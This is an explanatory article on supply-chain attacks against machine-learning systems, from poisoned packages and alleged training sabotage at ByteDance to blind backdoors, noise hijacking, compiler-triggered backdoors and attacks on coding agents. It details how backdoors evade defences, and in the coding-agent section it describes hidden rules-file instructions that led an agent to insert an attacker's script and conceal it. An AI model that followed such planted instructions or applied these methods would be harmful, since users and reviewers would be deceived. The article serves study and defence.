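Security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed in January 2024 that they could have altered releases of PyTorch. The project ran some workflows on its own machines and did not fully reset them between jobs. A maintainer had to approve code from first-time contributors before it ran, but not code from people whose earlier work the project had accepted. The researchers therefore submitted a small correction, which PyTorch accepted. Their next proposal ran code on one of the machines and left a program that could collect tokens from later jobs. With those tokens, they could have replaced files that users download. They reported the weakness in August 2023 without altering a release, and their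 work does not show that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Attackers again hid code in Python startup files less than a month after the October attack on LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on 17 November. After PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1, the attacker still managed to publish version 1.26.2. Both loaded the genuine core of the framework, so agents worked as usual while a startup file stole credentials. The malware also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, so replacing stored passwords might not be enough. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month, far fewer than LiteLLM. None of the security companies that analysed the attack explained how the attacker had gained the right to publish.

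### Stolen keys rather than altered answers

The malware in LiteLLM and `agent-framework` stole credentials, and the Ultralytics malware mined cryptocurrency. Published accounts of these attacks describe no code that changed a model's answers, although analysts were mainly looking for stolen data and suspicious network traffic.

The October attacker could probably have changed answers on some machines. Part of the malware checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address, and would download and run more Python code from that server. The file was empty when Socket's researchers looked at it on 21 October, but its owner could have added an address later. On a LiteLLM gateway, such code could have edited a question before it reached the model or an answer before it reached the user. The requests would still have succeeded, and speed and error rates could have stayed normal.

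Attackers may prefer to steal credentials because they can use or sell them immediately, while someone who alters a model's answers needs a reason to want particular wrong answers. An insider may have such a reason. ByteDance, for example, blamed an intern for the sabotage of its model training in 2024.

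## Training code altered on purpose

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him. It accused him of altering code to disrupt the training of a research model. Former colleagues say that he edited PyTorch on a shared machine, so that correct training scripts produced damaged models. ByteDance's reported statements are less detailed.

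### What ByteDance and the court have said

The story spread on Chinese social media in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that posts described code injected into a cluster of graphics chips and damage of up to $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company called the rumours of multimillion-dollar losses and more than 8,000 affected chips "seriously exaggerated". According to 杨 (Yang, 2026) in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, the company also said that the interference had affected only research inside the intern's own team, and not ByteDance's online services or main language models.

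According to an internal notice of 5 November 2024, reported by 虎嗅 (Huxiu) in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), Tian wrote and altered code in June and July to attack the project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The reported wording does not identify the code.

ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The court rejected both requests but ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). According to some reports, he also lost all his intern pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of that pay plus some legal costs, so the two may not be separate penalties. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. News reports of the judgment mention no finding about which files he changed.

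On a podcast that month, Tian admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said he did it because that intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and stopping their programs. He said he had never touched anyone else's experiments, and rejected the word "poisoning". If he is right, the case involved no silent change, since people notice when a job stops. ByteDance's notice suggests he did more than stop jobs, but "altered code" could also describe code that stops a job.

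### What former colleagues allege

Former colleagues published a long technical account on the day the podcast appeared. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) retells it and cautions that it gives only one side and that Tian had not yet replied. Phoenix Tech counts three named witnesses and Huxiu counts five. Some of the witnesses worked on the affected projects, so they know the faults first-hand but are not neutral.

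They date the first interference to March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance does. The target was LlamaGen, a small project to generate images from text descriptions. According to Z Finance, a script mixed random noise into the lists of numbers that represented the descriptions, then rescaled each list to its original length. Huxiu says the noise went into the weights of the program that produced these lists. Two lists can have the same length but represent different things. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5 but point in different directions. A monitor that checked only the length would therefore miss the change, while the image generator learned from meaningless descriptions.

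The colleagues say the interference then moved to Goku, a much larger video project that ran on about 100 machines. Its training kept failing from May to July, and engineers in several cities worked in shifts to find the cause. On 30 July one of them inspected a machine that had failed repeatedly and found edits in its installed copy of PyTorch.

The edited component, `DistributedSampler`, divides the training data among the chips. Normally every chip shuffles the list of examples with the same random seed and takes a different share of the result. The altered version allegedly took its seed from the clock, in nanoseconds, so each chip would shuffle differently and the shares would overlap. With 100 chips, the chance that a given example reaches no chip in one pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Over several passes the model would still see nearly all the data, so the greater harm may have been that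 engineers could no longer repeat a failed run exactly.

The colleagues say they found more scripts in Tian's personal folder the next day. One occasionally reversed the training step on certain chips, which pushed the model towards a higher loss. Another enlarged the gradients but reported a normal size to the monitoring charts. A script for loading weights replaced invalid numbers with zeros, so a ruined model could keep training for days.

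Some of the alleged changes would have caused obvious failures that looked like hardware faults. One script made a process skip a synchronisation step with a probability between 2⁻¹⁸ and 2⁻²¹, which would leave all the other processes waiting for it. If 256 processes each had that chance of skipping once per training step, a run would freeze about every 1,000 steps at the higher probability and every 8,000 at the lower.

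Login records reportedly showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. He also attended the debugging meetings, where he could have learned what his colleagues planned to check next. This would be strong evidence if accurate, but no independent examination of the files or logs is public.

An edit to a shared installation of PyTorch can affect every job that uses it, even if nobody touches the training scripts. Pinning PyTorch to a version number would not help, because the edited copy keeps the same version number. Comparing its files with the official release would reveal the edit, but checking the file dates might not, because the scripts that made the edit allegedly restored the old dates.

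An altered public package would cause the same problems in many organisations at once, but investigators anywhere could download and examine it. The alleged edits at ByteDance stayed on one company's machines, where outside maintainers and package registry staff couldn't see them. An insider also doesn't need a stolen publishing token, and can watch the investigation from inside the company.

### How a blind backdoor works

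The alleged sabotage made models fail, which eventually led engineers to the machine. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to work well so that people will use it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model that still works well by changing only the code that computes the loss.

The attack is called blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker knows the general task, such as classifying photographs, but cannot change the optimiser, which updates the weights, or settings such as the learning rate. Once training starts, the altered code receives each batch of data and the current model, as any code that computes the loss does.

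Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify any photograph with a certain nine-pixel pattern as a hen. For each batch, the altered code first computes the main-task loss *M*, which measures the model's errors on the original pictures and their correct labels. It then copies the pictures, adds the pattern, labels the copies "hen" and computes the backdoor loss *B*, which measures the model's errors on those copies. It returns the combined loss

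*aM* + *bB*

where *a* and *b* are not negative and add up to 1. The rest of the training program lowers this number as it would any other loss, so the model learns both tasks. The altered pictures exist only in memory while the program runs, and an inspection of the dataset would not find them.

The attacker can't choose good values for *a* and *b* in advance, because the right values depend on the model and the data. If *b* is too large, the model gets worse at ordinary pictures, and if *b* is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore calculates the gradient of each loss during training and chooses the values that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

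To see why this protects ordinary accuracy, suppose the main-task gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−2, 2), so the tasks partly conflict. With equal weights, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 1), and a small step in the opposite direction raises the main-task loss. The shortest combination has *a* = 10/13 and *b* = 3/13, which gives about (0.31, 0.46). A small step against this gradient lowers both losses by the same amount. In general, a small enough step against the shortest combination does not raise either loss on that batch. Real optimisers adjust the step further, so in practice this is only a tendency. Few ordinary pictures contain the trigger, so the tasks also conflict less than they might seem to.

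### What the backdoored models did

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four kinds of task. Each pair of figures in the table compares a normal model with a backdoored one.

| Task | Trigger | Response to trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Success on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
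| Classify photographs, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Classify photographs, fine-tuned | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Classify photographs, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1–10% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
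| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | "Positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

A trigger can switch a model to a different task, not just force one fixed answer. Given a picture of 73, the number-reading model returned 10 (7 + 3) with one pattern and 21 (7 × 3) with the other. The face-counting model switched to the more intrusive task of recognising four particular people, although it did so much less reliably.

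The attack on film reviews is the most relevant to language models. The researchers put their code into a copy of `transformers` and fine-tuned a text classifier on 10,000 reviews. Any reviewer who mentions Ed Wood unknowingly activates this backdoor, so nobody has to tamper with a review. The normal model's 53% probably reflects that about half of the reviews were positive anyway.

On the number-reading task, automatic balancing improved ordinary accuracy less than the paper claims. The paper reports an advantage of 3% or more over fixed weights, but its accuracy figures are 96.0% and 94.5%, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points. Equal fixed weights also gave the two backdoors success rates of 93% and 94%, so guessing equal weights would have worked nearly as well, although a blind attacker could not have known that beforehand.

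The researchers also tested the attack against three defences. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a model give every picture the same label, which may be a trigger. SentiNet looks for a region of the picture that dominates the model's decision. To evade each of these two defences, the researchers added another loss that trained the model to look normal to that defence. The third defence, gradient shaping, limits the influence of unusual examples and adds noise to the gradients. It failed against the unmodified attack because the backdoor loss was part of every batch, so it was not unusual. In all three tests, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

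The researchers concluded that their attack could evade any known defence. They listed 18 defences and tested one from each of three groups, so their conclusion about the other 15 depends on how similar those are to the ones tested. Most of the defences were designed for people who distrust their data or bought a model from someone else, so a company that trains its own model on its own data would have little reason to run them.

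Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a different defence based on the computational graph, the record of operations that connects a model's input to its loss. The backdoor loss requires the model to process additional inputs, which adds branches to this graph. An expert could approve and sign the correct graph, and the training program could compare the graph at each training step with the signed version. It would have to check every step because the attack works even if it runs only occasionally. The researchers built a prototype but did not report how often it raised false alarms. The defence would miss most of the changes alleged at ByteDance, since the optimiser and the data sampler lie outside the graph.

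### Attacks through the order of the data

An attacker can target the sampler even if every example and every line of loss code is correct. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can slow a model's learning, undo it or plant a backdoor.

The order of training examples matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Example A pulls it towards 0, example B pulls it towards 1, and each step moves it halfway. If A comes first, the weight ends at 0.5. If B comes first, it rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.25. Random shuffling spreads such effects across the data, but an attacker can choose an order in which many of them push the weights the same way.

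The attacker's code chooses an order by training a second model alongside the real one and using it to estimate each example's effect. To plant a backdoor, it selects groups of genuine examples whose combined gradient resembles the gradient that examples containing the trigger would produce. Shumailov and colleagues found that a single pass through the data in a harmful order could erase earlier progress. The attack needs more access than a blind backdoor because the code has to see the data, and it also requires a good deal of extra computation.

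A team can make this attack harder by recording the random seed and later recalculating the order in which the chips should have received the training data. This check would fail if the seed came from the clock, as alleged at ByteDance, and the program didn't record it. However, the alleged edit only scrambled the order and didn't choose one to teach the model something.

The experiments on both attacks used models far smaller than today's chatbots. The film-review classifier had 82 million weights and chose between two labels. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test either attack on a large language model or propose a defence specifically against it.

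### Whether reviewers would notice

Many engineers would expect a reviewer to catch such code, and for the blind backdoor this is reasonable. The code has to make altered copies of the data, run the model on them and balance two losses, none of which an ordinary loss function needs to do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's simplified example adds only about half a dozen lines to the training loop, but those lines call other functions that the attacker also has to put somewhere. The researchers say that inspection can reveal such a backdoor.

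They doubted that anyone was inspecting the code closely enough. In 2020 they looked at the tests for three popular PyTorch-based libraries, fairseq, `transformers` and fast.ai, and found that these checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value, so a backdoored loss would pass. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, also notes that loss code is hard to audit and test in practice. It describes code poisoning as the kind of backdoor attack with the most potential victims, because so many projects use the same low-level library.

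The accidental averaging error in `transformers` remained in public code for years, which partly supports these doubts. But the error looked like a sensible formula that a reviewer could read and agree with. An attacker who only wants to make models slightly worse could submit a similar mistake and plausibly call it an accident, while a backdoor tied to a particular trigger is harder to disguise.

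Reviewers also see only the changes that someone submits. At ByteDance, the alleged edits went straight into an installed library. Many companies keep private copies of public libraries, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that outsiders don't know how carefully anyone reviews these copies.

An attacker may be able to change how a training library behaves without editing its files. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, explain that all the Python packages in a running program share the same memory. Once a program loads a compromised package, that package can replace PyTorch's functions and values. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers used an unrelated package to change PyTorch's value of π to 3.0. Reviewing PyTorch's source code or comparing its files with the official release would not reveal the change.

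A machine-learning library can depend on hundreds of other packages, which gives an attacker many places to hide a change. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for `transformers`, compared with 14 for `requests`, a common package for fetching web pages. They also examined security discussions in 50 popular machine-learning projects and found about as much awareness of such attacks as in other open-source projects. Awareness was lower in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, on which many of the other projects depend, than in the applications built with them.

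Even reviewers who are looking for sabotage often miss it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted flaws in machine-learning research code and asked people and AI models to find them. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, included the right repair among its top five suggestions 53% of the time. Human auditors, who had two hours and relied heavily on language models, did so 54% of the time. Those flaws were in research projects. More people might eventually read the code of a widely used library, but few reviewers would spend two hours searching a routine update for sabotage.

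## Altered outputs from unaltered weights

A company that downloads an open model can compute a hash of the weights and compare it with the one the developer published. If they match, the company has the developer's file, and nobody has planted a backdoor in it along the way. But the weights only partly determine an answer. Researchers have changed a system's outputs without altering its weights by controlling its random numbers, editing the script that handles its answers, and exploiting the way a compiler rounds numbers.

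### What a hash of the weights covers

A system's output *y* can be written as

*y* = *g*(*f*(*θ*, *t*(*x*), *r*))

where *x* is the user's request, *t* is the code that prepares it, *θ* stands for the weights, *f* is the program that runs them, *r* is the random numbers that program draws, and *g* is the code that handles the result before the user sees it. A hash of the weights covers only *θ*. Someone who can change any of the other parts can change *y* while the hash stays the same. The chat-template backdoors, for example, changed *t*.

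A behavioral test covers more than a hash does because it runs all the parts together, but its result applies only to the combination tested. A team that tests a model in PyTorch and then compiles it for a phone deploys a different *f* from the one it tested.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the official release is harmless. If the model's developer is the attacker, the victim's copy matches the official file.

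### Controlling the noise in image generators

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random-number generator of three image models without changing their weights. All three were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. Developers train such a model by adding noise to real pictures and having the model predict the added noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt to help predict which part of the current values is noise, and the program uses that prediction to move closer to a clean picture.

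Stable Diffusion, the family of models in this experiment, works on a compressed version of the picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this version has 16,384 numbers, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. If *x* is one of these numbers partway through the process, it combines a clean value *x*₀ and some noise *ε*:

*x* = √*α* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *α*) · *ε*

Here *α* rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. Suppose *α* is 0.25, the clean value is 1 and the noise is 0.5, so *x* is about 0.93. If the model predicts the noise correctly, the program subtracts 0.43, divides by 0.5 and recovers the clean value of 1. Early predictions are rough, so the program mixes much of the predicted noise back into its estimate, raises *α* slightly and repeats the process. The researchers used 50 steps.

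With a common method called DDIM, the program can do all this without drawing more random numbers after the start. The starting noise and the prompt then completely determine the picture, as long as the weights, settings and arithmetic stay the same. Users rely on this when they set a random seed to recreate a picture they liked. An attacker who controls the noise can in effect choose the seed for them.

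The attack needs only a few lines of code in a package that the image program loads. These lines replace the function that supplies the noise, much as Gao and colleagues changed PyTorch's value of π from an unrelated package. One version of the replacement always returns the same stored noise. Another draws every random number from a generator with a fixed seed, so the attack also works with methods that add fresh noise at each step.

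The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL with their official weights, running ten prompts ten times each. They compared the pictures using a standard measure of structural similarity, on which 1 means identical. Under attack, repeated runs of a prompt always scored 1.00. Normal runs averaged 0.19, 0.18 and 0.40 for the three models. Version 1.5 still scored 1.00 under attack when the program added fresh noise at each step.

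A score of 1.00 means that repeated runs matched, as they should in any program with a fixed seed. It isn't evidence that an attacker can make the model draw anything for any prompt. To get a particular picture, the attacker has to know the prompt in advance, find noise that produces the picture from that prompt, and wait for a user to enter the prompt.

When the attacker didn't know the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.28, depending on how strongly the program made the model follow the prompt. At the strength used in the main tests, it was 0.22. That is twice the 0.11 measured in the same comparison with truly random noise, but only a little above the 0.18 for two normal pictures from one prompt. Fixed noise may give pictures a similar layout, but the prompt still strongly influences what they show. The paper's claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is therefore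 too strong.

The researchers also used the attack to produce unsafe pictures, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker let 98% to 100% of them through. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the pictures a person would have considered unsafe. The paper also gives cosine distances of 2.2 and 2.6 between the prompt and the picture, which seem to be wrong because a cosine distance can't exceed 2.

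You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable. Checks on the weights would miss it, but a user who requested the same picture twice without setting a seed would get two identical results. An attacker could make this less obvious by fixing the noise only occasionally.

The proposed defence replaces the usual generator with a hardware card that measures a quantum process. The program converts these measurements into starting noise and passes it directly to the image model, so it never calls the compromised function for that noise. The defence returned similarity to normal levels on all three models. Preparing the noise took less than a millisecond, while generating a picture took three to five seconds.

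The quantum card probably isn't essential. The defence works because the noise reaches the model by a route the attacker hasn't altered. The researchers acknowledge that random numbers from the operating system or an ordinary processor would also stop these attacks, although they consider those sources less secure. Their proof that nobody can predict the quantum numbers doesn't cover the software between the card and the model. A malicious package in the same program could replace the function that reads the card, or overwrite the noise after it arrives.

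Language models also make random choices, and the researchers suggest that a similar attack could influence those choices, although they didn't test this. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A program can choose between them by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and taking the first token if the number is below 0.6, the second if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the third otherwise. An attacker who makes every draw 0.95 would get the third token each time. But the attacker couldn't select a token that the program had discarded before the draw, and would have no influence at temperature zero.

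The attacker has to run code inside the victim's image program, for example through a poisoned package or container image. The LiteLLM attacks show that this is realistic. However, the same access would let an attacker steal credentials or replace the finished picture with another. Hijacking the noise makes most sense for someone who wants the result to look like the model's own work. The researchers ran all the published tests on their own workstation and report no use of the method against real users.

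### What a runtime extension can reach

Some packages can access much more than the noise. Programs that train and run models, such as ONNX Runtime, accept extensions from outside developers to support many kinds of chips. These extensions often work directly on the numbers in memory, because copying them first would take too long.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how far this access goes. During training in ONNX Runtime, an extension can read and change the gradients and weights just before each update. In PyTorch, code must attach to particular points in the calculation to reach the same values. An extension for TensorRT, NVIDIA's program for running finished models, receives only the inputs to its own operation. The paper lists changing a finished model's output scores among the attacks the researchers built, and such an attack would leave the stored weights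 intact.

A reproducible build confirms that a package matches its source code, but neither it nor a signature covers what an extension does to a model's numbers while it runs. Five malware scanners raised no warning about Rahaman and colleagues' malicious extension, which is unsurprising because their public rules don't cover this type of attack. An attacker would have to persuade a team to install the extension, perhaps by advertising it as a way to speed up training. That is plausible, but the researchers demonstrated the attacks only in their own experiments.

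### A wrapper that alters finished answers

An attacker can also leave the model's calculations alone and change the answer afterwards. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines wrappers, the scripts that application developers put around a model to prepare prompts and format answers. A wrapper often comes with a metadata file that contains its settings. Developers may copy both files from a public demonstration even if they get the weights from a trusted source.

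The altered wrapper adds text to an answer only if two conditions hold:

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *a* and SHA256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*

In the first condition, *m* is a marker hidden in the wrapper, and *a* is a value stored in the metadata. HMAC is a keyed hash, a fingerprint computed from a text and a secret key *k*, so nobody without the key can produce a matching value. The second condition compares an ordinary hash of the wrapper *W* with another stored value, *h*. The wrapper first removes comments and extra spaces from its own text (*N*), so reformatting the file doesn't disable the attack, but changing the code does.

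This design splits the evidence between two files. The metadata contains only two random-looking strings, and the marker in the wrapper is invisible. For comparison, the researchers built one version with a readable condition in the metadata and another with a plain marker in the wrapper. Both versions changed the answer, but an inspector could find the cause in one file.

The researchers tried the attack with 15 models, including some, such as GPT-5.4-mini, that they could reach only through a company's service. The wrapper followed its two conditions every time. The added text, a visible banner, survived in 90% to 100% of final outputs, depending on the model. Because the wrapper acts after the model has finished, testing many models gives little evidence of how widely the attack would work. It mainly shows whether different styles of answer interfere with the banner.

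The model's own answer usually stayed intact beneath the banner. On six tests with right and wrong answers, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The researchers chose an obvious banner for safety but also tried subtler changes. Adding a disclaimer or emphasising part of the text worked every time. Reordering recommendations worked in 17% of cases and reordering sources in 0.5%, largely because few answers contained a suitable list.

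They then measured how often the altered text remained after four kinds of checks.

| Check | Altered text remained, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Inspection of the metadata | 71–80% |
| Scan of the wrapper | 69–78% |
| PromptShield, a detector of malicious instructions | 66–76% |
| Signature on the weights but not the wrapper | 73–82% |

The attack's measured success on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 98% to 75% when the weights were signed, which is difficult to explain because signing the weights can't remove a banner that an unsigned script adds. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to the way applications display, parse and filter answers, and they also say that a signature on the weights doesn't block the attack. The table is therefore weak evidence that any of the checks helps.

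Signing the wrapper and metadata together with the weights blocks the attack if the developer who signs them is honest. The researchers also built a filter that compares the wrapper with a trusted copy on every run and records which version produced each answer. The filter stopped the attack and added less than 0.5% to response time. It can't help an organisation whose trusted copy is already malicious.

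The researchers uploaded an application containing the altered files to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site raised a security warning. This test was closer to deployment than their others, but the application was their own and had no real victims.

The secret key makes the full attack less realistic. It isn't in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine that runs the application, for instance as an environment variable. An attacker who can only publish files can't do this, and without the key the wrapper would pass every answer through unchanged. An insider who helps deploy the application could supply the key, but could probably also alter answers in a simpler way. The versions without a key don't have this problem but are easier to find. Even in the full version, someone who read the wrapper closely would have a good chance of noticing code that checks two hashes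 and then adds text to an answer.

### A backdoor that appears after compilation

A compiler can activate a backdoor in a model without anyone tampering with the victim's software. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models that did not respond to a trigger when run in PyTorch but did after being compiled with an official, unmodified compiler. Earlier attacks used modified compilers, as in *ImpNet* (2024), or models trained so that their backdoors appeared after quantization.

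The attack uses the small rounding differences that compilers introduce when they rearrange a calculation. When the researchers compared ordinary models before and after compilation on 100 pictures, the outputs differed by less than a millionth and every predicted label stayed the same.

The attacker can turn such a tiny difference into a switch by using an activation layer, a part of the network that typically replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The attacker first designs a small patch that, when added to a picture, raises a value just before this layer above its level for any ordinary picture. Suppose the value is at most 0.8 for ordinary pictures, but with the patch it is 1.0000002 in the original model and 1.0000006 in the compiled one. The attacker then adjusts the model to subtract 1.0000004 from this value. The result is positive only when the compiled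 model receives a picture with the patch. Otherwise it is negative, and the activation layer replaces it with zero.

The attacker then retrains the later layers to give a chosen label when the value is positive and the correct label when it is zero. Because a compiled program doesn't provide the gradients that training requires, the researchers compiled only the early layers, recorded their outputs, and used these to train the later layers in PyTorch. When either the specially designed patch or the carefully chosen threshold was missing, the trigger worked about 66% of the time both before and after compilation, so a test of the original model could have revealed it.

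The main experiments covered six image classifiers and three compilers: PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. The researchers ran each combination on an Intel processor and on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics chip. The table gives the results for PyTorch's compiler on the graphics chip.

| Model and number of labels | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after compilation |
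|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 | 10.80% | 100% | 87.65% |
| VGG16, 10 | 9.96% | 100% | 90.09% |
| ResNet18, 100 | 1.26% | 100% | 76.13% |
| VGG19, 100 | 1.02% | 99.98% | 72.71% |
| ResNet34, 200 | 0.71% | 99.90% | 65.50% |
| ResNeXt29, 200 | 0.89% | 96.65% | 63.64% |

Before compilation, the success rates were about what random guessing would give. After compilation, they ranged from 96.64% to 100% across all 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, though the paper's abstract reports a flat 100%. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.91% of ordinary pictures, so comparing them on such pictures would not reveal the backdoor. The altered models in the table were 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a victim who had never seen a clean version would have no reason for suspicion.

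Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the altered models scores similar to those of clean models. The researchers ran these detectors only before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, so the results don't show whether the same tools would find the backdoor in a compiled model.

The method also worked with two more compilers, TensorRT and IREE, and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which the researchers used to classify text. The trigger succeeded 99% of the time on these classifiers. Chen and colleagues did not test a model that writes text, such as a chatbot.

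The attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim will use. With one model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six compiler and hardware settings, although other models transferred less reliably. An attacker can also target a single setting. A model prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time in that setting, but only about 11% of the time in the other five, which is roughly the rate expected by chance. A team that tested its compiled model on different hardware from the deployed system could therefore miss the backdoor.

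The attacker has to train and publish a model, wait for someone to compile and deploy it, and then get the trigger into a picture that the system processes. Each step is realistic, since anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face and developers often compile models for phones and other small devices. But the attack may be fragile. It depends on differences of less than a millionth, and the main experiments used only one version of each compiler. When the victim trained three models further, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. The researchers demonstrated the backdoor only in the laboratory.

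### Changed labels in popular public models

The same researchers also looked for compilation effects in models they had not altered. They took the 100 most-downloaded models from Hugging Face in January 2025 and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip. For each model, they gradually adjusted ordinary pictures until the two most likely labels had almost equal scores, so that rounding could change which came first.

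If compilation changed the label, the researchers replaced the less important pixels with random values and checked whether the label still changed. They kept replacing pixels until the label changed in less than 80% of attempts. In 31 of the 100 models, they found a pattern that reliably produced different labels before and after compilation. They call these patterns "natural triggers".

This effect is much weaker than that of a planted backdoor. The label switches between two options that the model already rated almost equally likely, so an attacker can't impose any label they choose. The patterns are also large. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels, which would leave the pattern filling about half of a 224 by 224 picture, a common size for such models. Someone who can control that much of a picture may have easier ways to mislead a classifier.

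The researchers retrained three of their smaller models and still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers among 1,000 inputs per model. These findings come from their own tests of public models, and they don't report any deployed system that made a wrong decision because of a natural trigger.

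## Coding agents that read, choose and publish shared code

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on software for its user. The model receives the user's request and some of the project's files, then writes a command, such as one to edit a file or install a package. The program runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples.

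Coding agents follow instruction files that strangers may have written, choose packages that developers once chose themselves, and can publish their own code. Harmful changes can enter shared software through each of these activities, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

### Hidden instructions in project files

Many software projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, covering which style and security rules to follow and which libraries to use. Cursor calls such files "rules files" and usually keeps them in a folder named `.cursor/rules`. Their text becomes part of the model's input, like the text that a chat template adds. Developers often copy rules files from public collections, and anyone who copies a project gets its rules files too.

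*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in such a file. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes some characters that most programs don't display. One set has an invisible counterpart for each English letter. A person who opens the file sees only the visible advice, but the model receives the numbers of all the characters and can read the hidden instructions.

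Pillar's file appeared to contain ordinary advice about web pages, but hidden text in it presented a script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent to create a simple page, it added a line that loads the script from a website the attacker controlled, and didn't mention the line in its reply. A second demonstration used the same method on GitHub Copilot.

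Karliner gives no success rate for either product, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked. The attack is also easier to detect than he suggests, because the extra line is visible in the finished page even though the instruction is not. A developer would probably notice the line when reading a ten-line page but might miss it when skimming a thousand-line change.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor in February 2025 and to GitHub in March. Cursor decided that users were responsible for the risk, and didn't change its position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. This check is simple and sensible, but it can't help with harmful instructions written in visible text.

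### Steering an agent towards a package

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could instead choose in advance which name a model recommends. They call this dependency steering. The attacker alters a skill, a reusable instruction file that developers add to an agent, and needs no access to the model's weights or the user's request.

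In most tests, the attacker's package was `awesome_request`, a made-up alternative to `requests`. The researchers gave five open models ordinary Python tasks and measured the share of answers that imported the package, included instructions to install it, or listed it as a dependency.

In the simplest version, the skill openly recommended the package. In the most elaborate version, a language model wrote a passage that resembled a company's security policy, and a language model scored how fully the target model had adopted the package. The system stored the tactics that worked and reused them. The table shows the share of answers that included the package.

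| Model | Open recommendation, tasks written by a language model | Optimised passage, same tasks | Optimised passage, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

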